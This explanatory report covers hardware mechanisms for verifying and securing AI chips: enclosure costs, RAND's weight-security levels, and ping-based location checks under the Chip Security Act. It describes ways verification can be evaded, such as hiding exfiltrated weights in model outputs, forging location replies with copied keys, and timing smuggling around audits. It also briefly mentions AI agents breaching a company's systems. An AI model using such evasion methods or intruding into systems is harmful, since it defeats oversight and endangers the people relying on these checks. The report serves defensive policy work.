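Their plan has four projects:

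| Project | Estimated person-years |
|---|---|
| Tamper-evident enclosure | 2–10 |
| Guarantee processor | 12–44 |
| Recording the accelerator's work accurately | About 24 |
| Checking the records against the rules | 4–14 or more |

The total is about 42 to 92 person-years. At an assumed $300,000 per person-year, the labour would cost $13 million to $28 million. The upper part of the paper's range presumably allows for making test chips, buying accelerators and paying outsiders to attack the design.

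The plan includes only an enclosure that shows tampering. It leaves an enclosure that disables the chip if it detects tampering as a possible separate project, and suggests that governments with classified knowledge may be better placed to judge whether that would work. The plan therefore has no cost estimate for the most expensive part of the original idea, an enclosure strong enough to enforce a treaty on an unwilling state.

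### Why a new design takes 3.7 to 7.9 years to spread

Building the protection into new accelerators would be more secure than adding it later, but would take longer. Petrie and Aarne add two periods:

| Step | Shortest | Longest |
|---|---|---|
| Add the changes to all leading accelerator designs | 1 year | 4 years |
| Wait until older accelerators are no longer useful for leading AI models | 2.7 years | 3.9 years |
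| Total | 3.7 years | 7.9 years |

The first line is the paper's own rough estimate, since Nvidia doesn't publish its design schedules. The second uses data from the research institute Epoch AI on how quickly new generations of Nvidia chips come to provide more computing power than old ones. Installed Nvidia computing power was growing about 2.3-fold each year. At that rate, the accelerators in use today would provide only 8% of the total in three years. If growth slowed to 1.5-fold a year, they would still provide 30%, and a developer could avoid the new protections for longer by using old chips.

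The period starts when manufacturers begin serious work. If they had begun when the study appeared, protected chips would have displaced the older ones between the end of 2028 and early 2033. If they began in December 2026, this would happen between 2030 and 2034.

Adding components to existing accelerators could be faster. The paper estimates that a well-funded outside project could reach deployment in two to four years if the parts fitted together easily. Otherwise, the project would have to wait for the accelerator designers.

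### Money and prototypes by late 2026

Philanthropists have paid for much of the early work. In 2024, Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn and two other funders planned to give $4.1 million, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEGs)* (2024). The largest recommended amounts were $1.34 million for two projects at Earendil and $1.23 million for Amodo Design. The recommended amount for TamperSec, which develops enclosures for AI hardware, was $461,000.

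A later call for proposals, Longview Philanthropy's *New funding round on hardware-enabled mechanisms (HEMs)*, offered another $2 million to $10 million. The money was for enclosures that fit leading Nvidia GPUs with little loss of speed, but also for other work, such as location checks. Even if both funders paid out everything they planned, the total would be $6 million to $14 million, which is around the bottom of Petrie and Aarne's range, and it would be divided among many teams.

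The US Department of Defense has a related project to build a secure GPU prototype, led by Northrop Grumman and based on mature commercial technology. The department's *Secure Edge/Internet of Things (SE IoT) Projects* (2025) lists $4.8 million for the prototype, more than the whole 2024 philanthropic round. The department wants it for equipment in the field, where an enemy might capture it.

Several teams have built parts of a flexHEG. Petrie and Aarne mention a prototype that monitors an accelerator's power use in fine detail. Another project, listed in the PL Network directory, reports showing prototypes of tamper-proof computing hardware at the AI Security Forum and other events. In a hiring notice posted by jonathan h, TamperSec says its product stops even nanometre-scale changes to AI chips.

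*Thwarting Key Extraction and Supply Chain attacks by Detonating GPUs* (BSides Las Vegas, 2025) describes one researcher's tests of the most drastic response to an alarm, physically destroying the accelerator. Four of the eight tests destroyed the chip. The destructive component cost about $9, but permits, safe transport and staff training would probably cost far more. A data centre would also have to be very confident in its alarms before installing such a device.

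Petrie and Aarne hoped for large-scale deployment by 2027, in time for the data centres that AI companies planned to build before 2030. The complete design is very unlikely to meet that date. A fully funded project that started in April 2025 could have begun deployment between April 2027 and April 2029, but the announced funding was much smaller and split between teams. A secret government programme could be further ahead, and Petrie and Aarne mention rumours of advanced US work on hardware security. Seals and cameras could still be ready for some data centres in 2027, combined with the attestation that accelerators already provide.

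### Could any enclosure stop a state?

*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* calls for protection against well-resourced attackers, possibly including states. Petrie and Aarne doubt that current technology can provide it. They think a state could probably defeat even the best enclosures now available, though they can't estimate how much each break-in would cost.

They answer that a treaty may need only to make large-scale cheating visible. Longview Philanthropy agrees. It expects that nobody can stop a state that openly breaks the rules, but that a state that wants to cheat secretly might give up if it feared discovery.

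Random inspections show why this could work. If a state has tampered with a share *p* of its accelerators and inspectors examine *k* of them at random, the chance of finding at least one tampered accelerator is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. Suppose the state has 100,000 accelerators and the inspectors examine 300.

| Accelerators tampered with | Chance of discovery |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 95% |
| 10 | 3% |
| 1 | 0.3% |

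The table assumes that inspectors always recognise a damaged enclosure. If they recognise only half of them, the chance of finding at least one of the 1,000 falls to 78%, which might still deter a state. A secret training run needs thousands of accelerators, so it would belong in the top row. But a thief might need to open only one accelerator to steal a model's weights, and inspectors would almost certainly miss it.

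Opening one device could also harm the verification system itself. In the basic version of the design, each accelerator encrypts its messages to all recipients with the same key. An attacker who broke into one recipient could read or forge messages from every accelerator that sends data to it.

A state that openly leaves the treaty doesn't care about inspections. It could assign thousands of experts to defeat the enclosures and then repeat a successful method on all its chips. An enclosure that disables the accelerator when tampered with would make this more expensive, especially if many attempts failed. If half the attempts ruined the chip, the state would lose half its computing power.

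The states would also have to trust the enclosure's designers. A country that helped to design it could leave a weakness that only its own engineers knew about, and experts can't check a physical barrier as rigorously as they can check software. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, suggest putting one bloc's enclosure inside the other's. They say this might, for example, raise the added cost from 5% to 10%. Two covers would presumably also trap more heat. Alternatively, each bloc could build the enclosures for the other's chips, since it would want them to be strong.

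### Checking from outside the chip

Some researchers try to avoid the problem by leaving the accelerators unmodified. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes a system that could in principle use off-the-shelf parts. The system relies on guards, access controls and inspections to make sure the equipment is correctly connected.

In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) propose recording a hash of all data that enters or leaves a data centre. Inspectors could later pick some hashes and ask the owner to prove, in a secure facility, that declared work produced the matching data. Both sides can watch the signals through passive optical splitters, so neither has to trust a chip made by the other. The researchers expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as a small engineering team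 for a few months. In their worst case, storing a year of data from 100,000 GPUs would require about €22.5 million of hard disks, less than 1% of the cost of the data centre.

The system can't yet block every hidden message. AI models choose their words partly at random, and a developer could use those choices to send out hidden data at tens of megabits per second. At 20 megabits per second, copying out a one-terabyte model would take less than five days. The whole building would also need physical monitoring, in case someone installed a secret connection.

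Another approach measures the electric current that a GPU draws. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) used a sensor outside the chip to record 23.4 hours of idling, training and ordinary use. The system learned the current patterns of permitted work and flagged at least 99.9% of the time segments that contained forbidden training, even when the operator tried to disguise it. When the operator alternated forbidden training with permitted work, the system detected all 188 episodes, typically within three seconds.

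The system raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. One alarm is too few for a reliable rate, but at that rate 100,000 GPUs would produce about 270,000 false alarms a day. Inspectors could not investigate them all, so they would need a much lower rate or a second test to filter the alarms. Each false alarm would only take time to check, whereas a false alarm in a self-disabling enclosure could cause the owner to lose an accelerator.

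## Protecting frontier model weights: whether AI developers have reason to pay

Missing a single opened accelerator is a more serious problem for an AI developer than for treaty inspectors, who can tolerate it. Leading developers have said since 2024 that they want accelerators to help protect their weights, and designing a tamper-protected accelerator would cost the companies that buy AI hardware almost nothing compared with what they already spend. It is less clear that they would accept slower or later chips, because guards are cheap at a large data centre and most thieves have easier options than opening a chip.

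### RAND's five security levels

*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the American research organisation RAND, gave developers and policymakers a common scale for rating how well model weights are protected from theft. RAND's researchers interviewed more than 30 experts, including security staff from AI companies and government, and listed 38 ways to steal a model's weights. They then defined five security levels (SL1 to SL5), each by the strongest attackers that a developer at that level could probably keep out.

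| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of what it asks of hardware |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Modern computers with a root of trust, such as a TPM |
| SL2 | Professionals making moderate or untargeted attempts | Servers that store the weights in encrypted form |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and dishonest employees | Separate machines for weights and their keys |
| SL4 | Most routine operations by leading state hackers | Confidential computing that withstands physical attacks; hardware limits on how fast data can leave |
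| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Complete isolation from outside networks; new devices, similar to HSMs, for running AI |

A developer can reach SL3 with ordinary servers and strict rules about who may use the weights. For SL4, the key to the weights must exist only inside the accelerator's TEE, which may run only approved code and release only the model's answers. The TEE must also resist physical attacks, and RAND noted that the GPU versions available in 2024 did not. Nvidia's confidential computing has matured since then, but its threat model still excludes skilled physical attackers.

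For SL5, RAND recommended developing something like an HSM with an interface for machine learning. Such a device would let a developer run a model whose weights no employee could copy. RAND considered SL5 impossible to achieve in 2024 and thought developers would probably need help from the national security community.

The experts disagreed most about the top two levels. Some believed the SL3 measures were enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. The experts overwhelmingly agreed that confidential computing was the right next step. This agreement is good evidence of demand for encryption and attestation, but weaker evidence of demand for tamper sensors, which would add further costs.

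### What developers have asked for

OpenAI's *Reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced AI* (2024) named three things the company wanted from accelerators:

- Each GPU should be able to prove that it is genuine and unaltered.
- The weights should stay encrypted until they reach the GPU.
- A developer should be able to encrypt weights so that only chosen GPUs can decrypt them.

OpenAI explained that model weights are harder to protect than most valuable files because they have to be online to be useful. The owner of a rarely used key can keep it in a guarded offline device, but a model that answers customers has to stay on running servers all day.

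None of the three requests requires a chip that can detect drilling. OpenAI did insist that data-centre technicians must not be able to access the weights without authorisation. It also suggested research into tamper-evident systems and remote switches that wipe data, but listed these under building security. Nvidia has since met the first request and part of the second. Its design for protecting models still decrypts the weights in the main processor's memory, where an interposer might capture them.

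The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit with closer ties to several developers, has gone further. Founded in March 2025, it wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. Its draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, from March 2026, assumes an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion. The task force wants tamper protection wherever an accelerator handles unencrypted data, including its computing cores and memory. It finds Nvidia's Blackwell chips inadequate partly because they depend on the main processor's TEE to isolate their memory and check their code.

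The draft's acknowledgments include OpenAI's chief information security officer and Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, with a note that the people listed don't necessarily endorse all of it. The draft allows each developer to choose its own tamper-protection mechanisms. It therefore shows that senior security staff take the problem seriously, but not that their employers will buy a particular product.

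Developers have also started designing systems around existing hardware. A paper published by Anthropic outlines a way to protect both the customer's data and the model's weights by running the model inside TEEs. Nvidia's Confidential Bare Metal now offers developers similar protection.

Privacy could add to the demand for secure hardware. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* recounts how a lawsuit by the New York Times forced OpenAI to produce 20 million user chats. OpenAI then said it planned to encrypt messages on users' devices so that even OpenAI could not read them. The server would still have to decrypt the messages to process them, so such a service would probably need TEEs. The same hardware could also protect the developer's weights.

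### An hour of spending or $18.5 billion

*Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports planned capital spending for 2026 of $220 billion at Amazon, up to $205 billion at Alphabet, about $170 billion at Microsoft and up to $145 billion at Meta, which adds up to as much as $740 billion. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) calculates that the four companies spent more than $210 billion in the third quarter.

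The top of Petrie and Aarne's range for the development effort is $100 million. That is about 0.014% of $740 billion, and slightly more than these companies spent in an average hour of the third quarter.

Lost speed would cost far more than development. Capital spending also covers buildings and power equipment, so this estimate assumes that only half of the total, or $370 billion, buys computing hardware that the protection would slow down. A 5% loss of performance would then cost $18.5 billion, 185 times as much as the development effort.

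The companies would not need to protect all of this hardware, because much of it never holds a leading model's weights. The next table shows the cost of protecting only part of it. The last column assumes that secure chips arrive six months late and that ordinary chips improve by 30% a year, as in the opening cost example.

| Share of the $370 billion protected | Development | 5% slowdown | Six-month delay |
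|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $100 million | $18.5 billion | $45 billion |
| 10% | $100 million | $1.85 billion | $4.5 billion |
| 1% | $100 million | $185 million | $455 million |

Development costs more than the slowdown only if the companies protect less than about 0.5% of the hardware. For buyers of this size, the one-off development cost is no longer the obstacle, but the slowdown and delay may be. The companies also have little spare cash. Quiroz-Gutierrez found that Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and SpaceX all spent more in the third quarter than their operations brought in.

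There is some evidence that a developer will accept delay for security. In August 2026, SecurityWeek reported that OpenAI had paused some of its training for two weeks and put its largest planned training run on hold. Two weeks is 3.8% of a year, close to the average slowdown that Nvidia measured for its confidential mode. But OpenAI acted after a security incident and after tests suggesting that its next model might have critical hacking abilities. It may consider the theft of weights from an opened chip much less urgent.

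In a rough calculation, if a developer protects $3.7 billion of hardware, pays the whole development cost itself and accepts a 5% slowdown, the total cost is $285 million. If the protection lowers the risk of theft by two percentage points over the hardware's life, the developer has a purely commercial reason to pay for it only if a theft would cost the developer more than $14 billion.

Training costs alone don't justify that figure. RAND cites estimates of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Newer models presumably cost much more, but a developer whose model is stolen still has the model. Its main losses would be customers and its technical lead.

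Theft of the weights could harm other people much more than the developer, because a thief can run the model without the developer's restrictions or monitoring. This is an externality, like the harm from a lost government laptop. A developer that counts only its own losses will spend too little on protection, which is a reason for public funding. *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, by Nevo, who also led the RAND study, proposes a national programme to protect American AI systems and puts hardware security first on its list of needs.

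### Guards and locked halls

A developer can protect an ordinary accelerator by keeping people away from it. At SL3, RAND calls for at least two locked entrances or staffed checkpoints between any public area and the machines. The SL5 draft adds entry chambers with two interlocking doors and does not let anyone be alone with the hardware.

Such measures become cheaper per chip as a site grows. Suppose a data centre needs 100 extra guards and escorts at $150,000 each per year, or $60 million over four years. At a site with 100,000 accelerators, that is $600 per accelerator, much less than the $1,500 cost of a 5% slowdown on a $30,000 chip. At a site with 5,000 accelerators, the same staff would cost $12,000 per accelerator. A small site could manage with fewer people, but it would still need a guard on duty day and night. Tamper-protected chips therefore make more financial sense for models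 that run at many small sites than for those that run at one huge site.

Another substitute is to limit how much data can leave the building. For SL4, RAND suggests limiting the data that leaves the protected machines each year to about 5% of the size of the weights. For a one-terabyte model, that would be 50 gigabytes a year, so copying out the whole model would take 20 years. RAND warns that a compressed or partial copy might be nearly as useful, and recommends assuming that the weights are at least ten times smaller than they are. At 50 gigabytes a year, a 100-gigabyte copy would still take two years to steal.

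The limit works well for a research model with few users. It would be awkward for a public service, because 50 gigabytes a year is only about 1,600 bytes, or 270 words, per second, and a busy server can easily produce more. The limit also would not stop a technician who copies the weights through an interposer and carries the copy out by hand.

Guards may also work for a cloud company the developer doesn't trust, or answer to another government if the site is abroad. In its 2025 security terms for partner countries, OpenAI promised that nobody would gain access without its direct approval. A tamper-resistant chip would make such a promise easier to keep.

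The protection would have to cover every site that holds the same weights. elsiejang1's *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads* points out that a model is only as secure as the weakest chip and data centre that run it. A developer could buy tamper-protected accelerators for most of its servers and still have the weights stolen from an older cluster without that protection.

At the highest security levels, RAND treats hardware protection and guards as complements. SL4 requires four independent layers of security and SL5 requires eight, and each should hold even if all the others fail. A bribed guard can let a thief into the building but can't stop a well-designed chip from erasing its keys when the thief opens it. A developer will have trouble finding eight independent layers without using the chip, although RAND does not specifically require a chip that erases its keys.

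### Thieves who never open a chip

A criminal case from October 2026 supports the view that chips are the wrong place to spend the money. US authorities charged an OpenAI engineer with hiding a recorder in a conference room to capture conversations about the company's technology, according to ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026). TechSpot's *OpenAI employee arrested for allegedly hiding recording device in executive meeting room* (2026) reports that OpenAI had found the device around 30 September and saw no sign that anyone had reached its model weights. The engineer pleaded not guilty.

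In the other incident, the security startup Cathedral said its AI agents had entered Anthropic's business systems through third-party software in under 12 hours and reached salary records and internal messages. According to eSecurity Planet's *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems* (2026), Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion that exposed some customer details but no model weights.

Tamper-protected chips would have made no difference in either case. But both incidents are weak evidence about how someone would steal weights, because neither reached them. A recorder can capture research ideas, and RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) explains that a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen can give some of them away. A terabyte of weights can't be overheard, so a thief has to copy them from a machine, or at least get the model's answers and train an imitation on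 them.

Hackers and dishonest employees are still more likely to copy the weights through software than by physically tampering with the hardware. Secure accelerators can help against software attacks too. If the accelerator refuses unapproved code and the server can't read its memory, an attacker who takes over the server can't simply command the accelerator to output the weights. But the SL5 task force warns that an attacker could combine permitted operations in a sequence that leaks the weights. A tamper sensor would not detect such an attack, which resembles the one Bond and Clayton carried out with commands on IBM's 4758.

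Attackers could also go through suppliers, because a back door in the chip could bypass all its other defences. The task force therefore wants chipmakers to guard against tampering during design and production, and buyers to test a sample of accelerators before accepting delivery.

Only seven of RAND's 38 attack methods fall under unauthorised physical access, and they include armed break-ins and military takeover. The count doesn't measure how likely each method is, but it suggests that a developer with poor software security should fix that first. RAND also warns that extra spending on one kind of defence doesn't make up for a gap in another. A state that finds the software well protected may turn to the hardware, perhaps with tools it has already developed for other targets.

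Leaving hardware until last is a problem because it takes years to design. A developer can correct a software flaw in days or weeks, but adding sensors to an accelerator means waiting for a new generation of chips. The SL5 task force therefore began with the measures that take longest.

### A lead of three months

Stolen weights also lose their value quickly. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), Sebastian Raschka estimates that the best model anyone can download is about three months behind the best closed models on public sale. Someone who steals one of those closed models therefore gains roughly three months over someone who waits for a free equivalent. It may seem odd to spend years designing a chip to protect weights that are worth so little after three months.

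Over four years of service, though, the chip could protect a long series of new models, each with its own lead over competitors. The developer would be paying to keep that lead permanently, and a competitor that could steal every new model would never have to catch up on its own.

Raschka's estimate also leaves out unreleased models. If someone stole a model three months before its launch and open models matched it three months after, the thief would have a six-month lead. The SL5 draft expects developers to use their most valuable models increasingly inside the company, to automate AI research. A thief could use such a model to develop the next one.

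The gap is also wider for some dangerous skills. Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026) reports a lag in hacking that is about twice the overall lag in Raschka's comparison. During those months, a thief could use a stolen frontier model to find software flaws that defenders had not yet repaired.

The argument from short-lived secrets is therefore fairly strong for a model already on sale but weak for an unreleased model in a research cluster. Nvidia's confidential mode, however, suits finished models better than the training clusters that hold the newest weights.

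### A few buyers and one dominant seller

Nvidia could make tamper protection common almost by itself. Kerravala (2026), in *Nvidia built the AI factory*, observes that nearly every AI workload relies on Nvidia's code. A developer that was alone in buying protected accelerators would fall slightly behind its rivals if those chips were 5% slower. But if Nvidia built the protection into all its leading accelerators, its customers would all lose the same speed, and the development cost would be spread over millions of chips.

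Nvidia may have little reason to add this protection. Customers who want its fastest accelerators have few good alternatives, so it probably loses few sales by leaving out the sensors. Most customers also have no weights that a state would want to steal, and they would object to paying for the protection. Intel faced a similar choice with SGX and removed the integrity tree for everyone. Nvidia could instead sell two versions of the same accelerator, as IBM did with the 4758, but it would then have to spread the development cost over fewer protected units.

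Nvidia is easier to persuade because it has few large buyers. Two or three of them could put the same demand in their contracts, and the SL5 draft already lists the features to ask for. They would have to ask early, because chipmakers need to include these features before tapeout, when they send the finished design to the factory. Petrie and Aarne estimate that adding such changes to all leading designs takes one to four years. If work began in December 2026, the new designs would be ready between the end of 2027 and the end of 2030, so the task force could easily miss its target of 2028 or 2029.

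The largest buyers of AI chips are not always the companies that would lose the most from a theft of model weights. Google and Meta develop leading models and own much of the hardware that runs them, so they would bear both the cost of protection and the loss from a theft. A cloud company that rents accelerators to other developers would be buying slower chips partly to protect its customers' property, so it would want those customers to pay more or at least commit to renting the protected machines.

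A developer can also avoid the dominant seller by designing its own chip. OpenAI has developed an accelerator called Jalapeño with the chipmaker Broadcom. It plans to first deploy the chip at the end of 2026 and to follow it with further generations. Like Microsoft with the Xbox One, OpenAI decides what goes into the chip and would itself suffer the loss. However, it would presumably spread the development cost over fewer chips than Nvidia does.

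OpenAI has shown some interest in using this influence. It advertised for a hardware security architect to bring its partners' designs into line with its requirements for trusted computing. Richard Ho, who leads the company's hardware work, has called for kill switches in AI clusters and secure execution paths in processors and accelerators, according to TechRadar's *The models are really devious*. Ho was mainly worried about models that misbehave, but a circuit that can shut down an accelerator could also respond to a thief if its designers connected it to a tamper sensor.

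## The Chip Security Act: whether law can create the demand

The Chip Security Act is a US bill that would make exporters of advanced AI chips check whether smugglers have taken them to China or another restricted country. In December 2026 it was close to passing as part of the annual defence bill. Few buyers have demanded tamper-protected accelerators so far, and a law could in principle create that demand. But the version that a House committee approved in March also accepts periodic audits, so a company might be able to comply without tamper-protected hardware by sending someone to count its chips.

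### How the chips reach China

The United States has restricted exports of its most advanced AI chips to China since 2022. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026), an interview with a researcher at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), gives one estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 of these chips to China in 2024 and 2025. That is enough for one or two of the leading AI supercomputers of early 2026.

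Estimates like this start from known cases. Indictments and investigative journalism have revealed more than ten smuggling schemes, which together set a minimum. Researchers at Epoch AI and the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) have built statistical models on these cases to estimate the total. The result depends heavily on how much smuggling they assume stays hidden. In an invented example where investigators found 50,000 chips, the total would be 100,000 if half the trade were hidden and 500,000 if 90% were. The 450,000 figure is therefore good evidence that the problem is large, though its exact size is uncertain.

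Smugglers usually claim that chips are going to a permitted country, often in Southeast Asia, and then ship them on to China, according to ASF and GeoComply's *Leveraging Existing Location Verification Technology to Adapt Export Controls*. A chip may pass through a server maker, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches its user, and any of them can divert it. *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026) also traces purchases by Chinese universities.

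Nvidia's accounts show that invoices reveal little about where chips are. In its 2025 financial year, 18% of its revenue came from customers billed in Singapore, but shipments to Singapore made up less than 2%, as Caro (2026) notes in *The question Nvidia was built not to ask*. Nvidia explained that customers used Singapore to centralise their invoices, so the gap doesn't prove smuggling. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in May 2025 that there was no evidence of diversion, but on 3 December 2026 he told the Senate Banking Committee that smuggling was happening.

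The Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces export controls for the Commerce Department, has very limited resources, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025) cites a Reuters investigation which found that officials have hidden tracking devices in some high-risk shipments. But a smuggler who finds a tracker can throw it away.

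### From a Senate bill to the defence bill

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. It covered high-performance chips in two existing export-control categories, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a revised version in March 2026. In July, lawmakers moved to add it and two other chip bills to the defence bill, and Beijing called the chip curbs a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

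On 3 December, Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval needed to add the three bills to the defence bill (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*). The defence bill's text, released on 8 December, includes new requirements for businesses to track their chips (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026, *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*). The House Rules Committee was due to take it up the next day, before final votes in both chambers (Techkoll, 2026, *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina*). The bill was not yet law on 9 December, but Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century.

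### What exporters would have to do

*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the main provisions of the March text, which negotiators may since have changed. An exported chip would need a "chip security mechanism" that can reliably show whether someone has diverted it. The mechanism could be software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure, and the definition expressly includes periodic audits or inventories at the customer's approved site. The Commerce Department would decide which of these to require.

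The table shows how the deadlines grew between the two versions. The last column assumes that the bill becomes law in December 2026.

| Requirement | May 2025 version | March 2026 version | Latest date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security mechanism for exported chips | 180 days | 1 year | December 2027 |
| Rule on reporting diversion and tampering | 180 days | 1 year | December 2027 |
| Assessment of enhanced mechanisms | 1 year | 2 years | December 2028 |
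| Enhanced mechanisms in exported chips | Mandatory if judged appropriate | Optional, within 2 years of the assessment | December 2030 |

The initial requirement covers only techniques that are "feasible and appropriate" on the day the bill becomes law. This practically rules out a new tamper-resistant design, which would take years to develop. The Commerce Secretary could choose to require such a design at the later stage, but only after judging it appropriate. Under the 2026 version, the Secretary "may" impose the stronger mechanisms, whereas the 2025 version used "shall". Rehman suspects that pressure from the chip industry lengthened the deadlines.

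Rehman also objects that "periodic" audits need not be a surprise. An owner who knows the date can move smuggled chips out before the auditors arrive, or perhaps borrow chips to fill the gaps.

The reporting rule may unintentionally give manufacturers a small reason to leave out tamper sensors. Companies would have to report cases where a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip has stayed out of restricted countries, including cases with evidence of tampering. A chip with tamper sensors would produce more of that evidence than a chip without them, so a manufacturer that included them might have to file more reports.

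### Locating a chip by the delay of a signal

The main technical alternative to audits is ping-based location verification. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with a secret key, and the server measures how long the reply takes. Light in optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres per millisecond, and the signal has to travel both ways, so:

greatest possible distance = 200 km per millisecond × round-trip time / 2

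If a server in Singapore receives the reply after 5 milliseconds, the chip is at most 500 kilometres away. Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, so a reply from there would take at least 26 milliseconds. A radio link can be up to one and a half times as fast as fibre, but that would only raise the distance limit for a 5-millisecond reply to 750 kilometres.

A quick reply shows that the chip is near the server, because no signal can travel faster than light. A slow reply proves very little, because the owner may have delayed it to make the chip seem further away, the network may be busy, or the cable may take an indirect route. The chip's own computation also adds delay. If it needs 10 milliseconds to compute the signature, it will seem up to 1,000 kilometres further away than it is.

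The checks therefore need servers fairly close to the chips. CSET's report *Tracking AI Chips* puts the number of servers needed at 39 to 500 worldwide, according to R Street Institute's *The Export Control Cascade Part 2* (2026). Even a nearby server can't always show which side of a border a chip is on. Hanoi is less than 200 kilometres from China, and a chip that replies to a server there in 3 milliseconds could be up to 300 kilometres away. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, an early study by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), finds the method much less precise than GPS but harder to fake, and precise enough to help enforce export controls.

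### Why the check depends on the chip's key

Suppose a smuggler sends an accelerator to Shenzhen and leaves an ordinary computer in Malaysia to respond to the location test in its place. If the computer forwards each random number to the accelerator for signing, the trip to Shenzhen and back adds more than 20 milliseconds. But if the smuggler has copied the accelerator's key, the computer can sign the number itself and reply at once. The test measures the distance to the key, so it locates the chip only if nobody can copy the key off the chip.

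Nvidia doesn't describe any sensor in its H100 that would erase this key during a break-in. Still, a smuggler would have to extract a different key from every accelerator, and would gain nothing from a physical attack that ruined a $30,000 chip. An attack that left the chip working could be profitable if it cost, say, $1,000 per chip. A flaw in the firmware that signs the replies would be worse, because smugglers could exploit it on every chip of the same model without opening any.

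A smuggler can also disconnect the chip from the internet, so that it sends no replies but otherwise works normally. The exporter would have to report that the chip had stopped replying, and an inspector could visit the site where it should be. But chips also stop replying because they break or because their owners keep them off the internet. A data centre that met RAND's highest security level, for example, would be cut off from outside networks and would fail an ordinary ping check. Its chips would need physical inspections or a trusted server inside the isolated network.

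### What CSET found about feasibility and cost

CSET's researchers compared five ways of locating chips: physical inspections, mail-in inspections, video inspections, inventory software and geolocation, which includes pings. They asked whether each was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only physical inspections and pings met all four criteria. According to Tavenner, the rest failed on security, and some were also inaccurate or hard to verify.

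The researchers then simulated more than 10 million scenarios, estimating the cost of each method and how many diverted chips it would find. Pings found at least as many chips per dollar as physical inspections in every scenario. This result depends on the researchers' assumptions, but it is unusual for one method to do at least as well as another across such a wide range of scenarios. CSET still considers inspections useful for following up suspicious results. It recommends that the Bureau initially accept any method that meets the four criteria, which would let a company choose inspections and leave its chips unchanged.

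CSET also compared three places to put the code that signs the replies. R Street summarises the results:

- **Software** is the cheapest option and the least secure.
- **Hardware** is the most secure, but it can't help with chips already in use.
- **Firmware** falls between them, and CSET recommends it. An update could add it to many existing chips.

The firmware option uses the TEE and attestation keys that recent accelerators already have. But some export-controlled chips have no TEE, so their manufacturers would need another method or a new design.

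A rough calculation suggests that pings would cost very little per chip. If each of 500 servers cost $20,000 a year to run (an invented figure), the network would cost $10 million a year, or $10 a year for each of a million chips. This leaves out the firmware work and the staff needed to investigate chips that don't respond, which may cost more than the servers. An occasional signature should have almost no effect on a chip's speed.

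### Who supports the bill and who opposes it

The bill's sponsors said in May 2025 that the necessary technology already existed. CNAS (2025) recommended software that lets owners prove their chips are not in China. IAPS had found that a software-only version seemed feasible and relatively cheap.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents Nvidia and other chipmakers, disagreed. In March 2026 it called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). But Representative Bill Foster, a Democrat who cosponsored the bill, said Nvidia's representatives told him in technical discussions, "yeah, of course we can do this", but never put it in writing. Nvidia did not respond when MIT Technology Review asked it to confirm this.

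Nvidia's products make Foster's story believable, though it is second-hand and he wants the bill to pass. In December 2025 Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence, a tool that lets customers monitor their chips and could indicate which country the chips are in. Nvidia's chips already sign attestations. The association could still be partly right, because a method that works on Nvidia's newest accelerators may not work on every chip the bill covers, and nobody has yet tested such a system globally against determined smugglers.

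The R Street Institute, a think tank that favours limited government, argues that the system could make chips less secure, because giving the TEE a path to the network would let attackers reach the component meant to protect customers' data. Attackers could also flood the servers with traffic or manipulate the delays. The danger from the network path seems smaller than R Street suggests, since TEEs already produce signed reports for remote customers. But new firmware can introduce flaws, and a flaw in code that every exported chip must run would affect a great many customers.

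Privacy is another objection. CAIS Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, answers that companies would hold the location data and alert the government only to credible evidence of diversion or tampering. It rejects comparisons with the Clipper Chip, a 1990s encryption device with a built-in way for the government to read messages. A location check, by contrast, gives nobody access to the data on a chip. The group's claim that companies would hold the location data is weaker, because the March text lets the Commerce Department keep a record of every exported chip's location and user.

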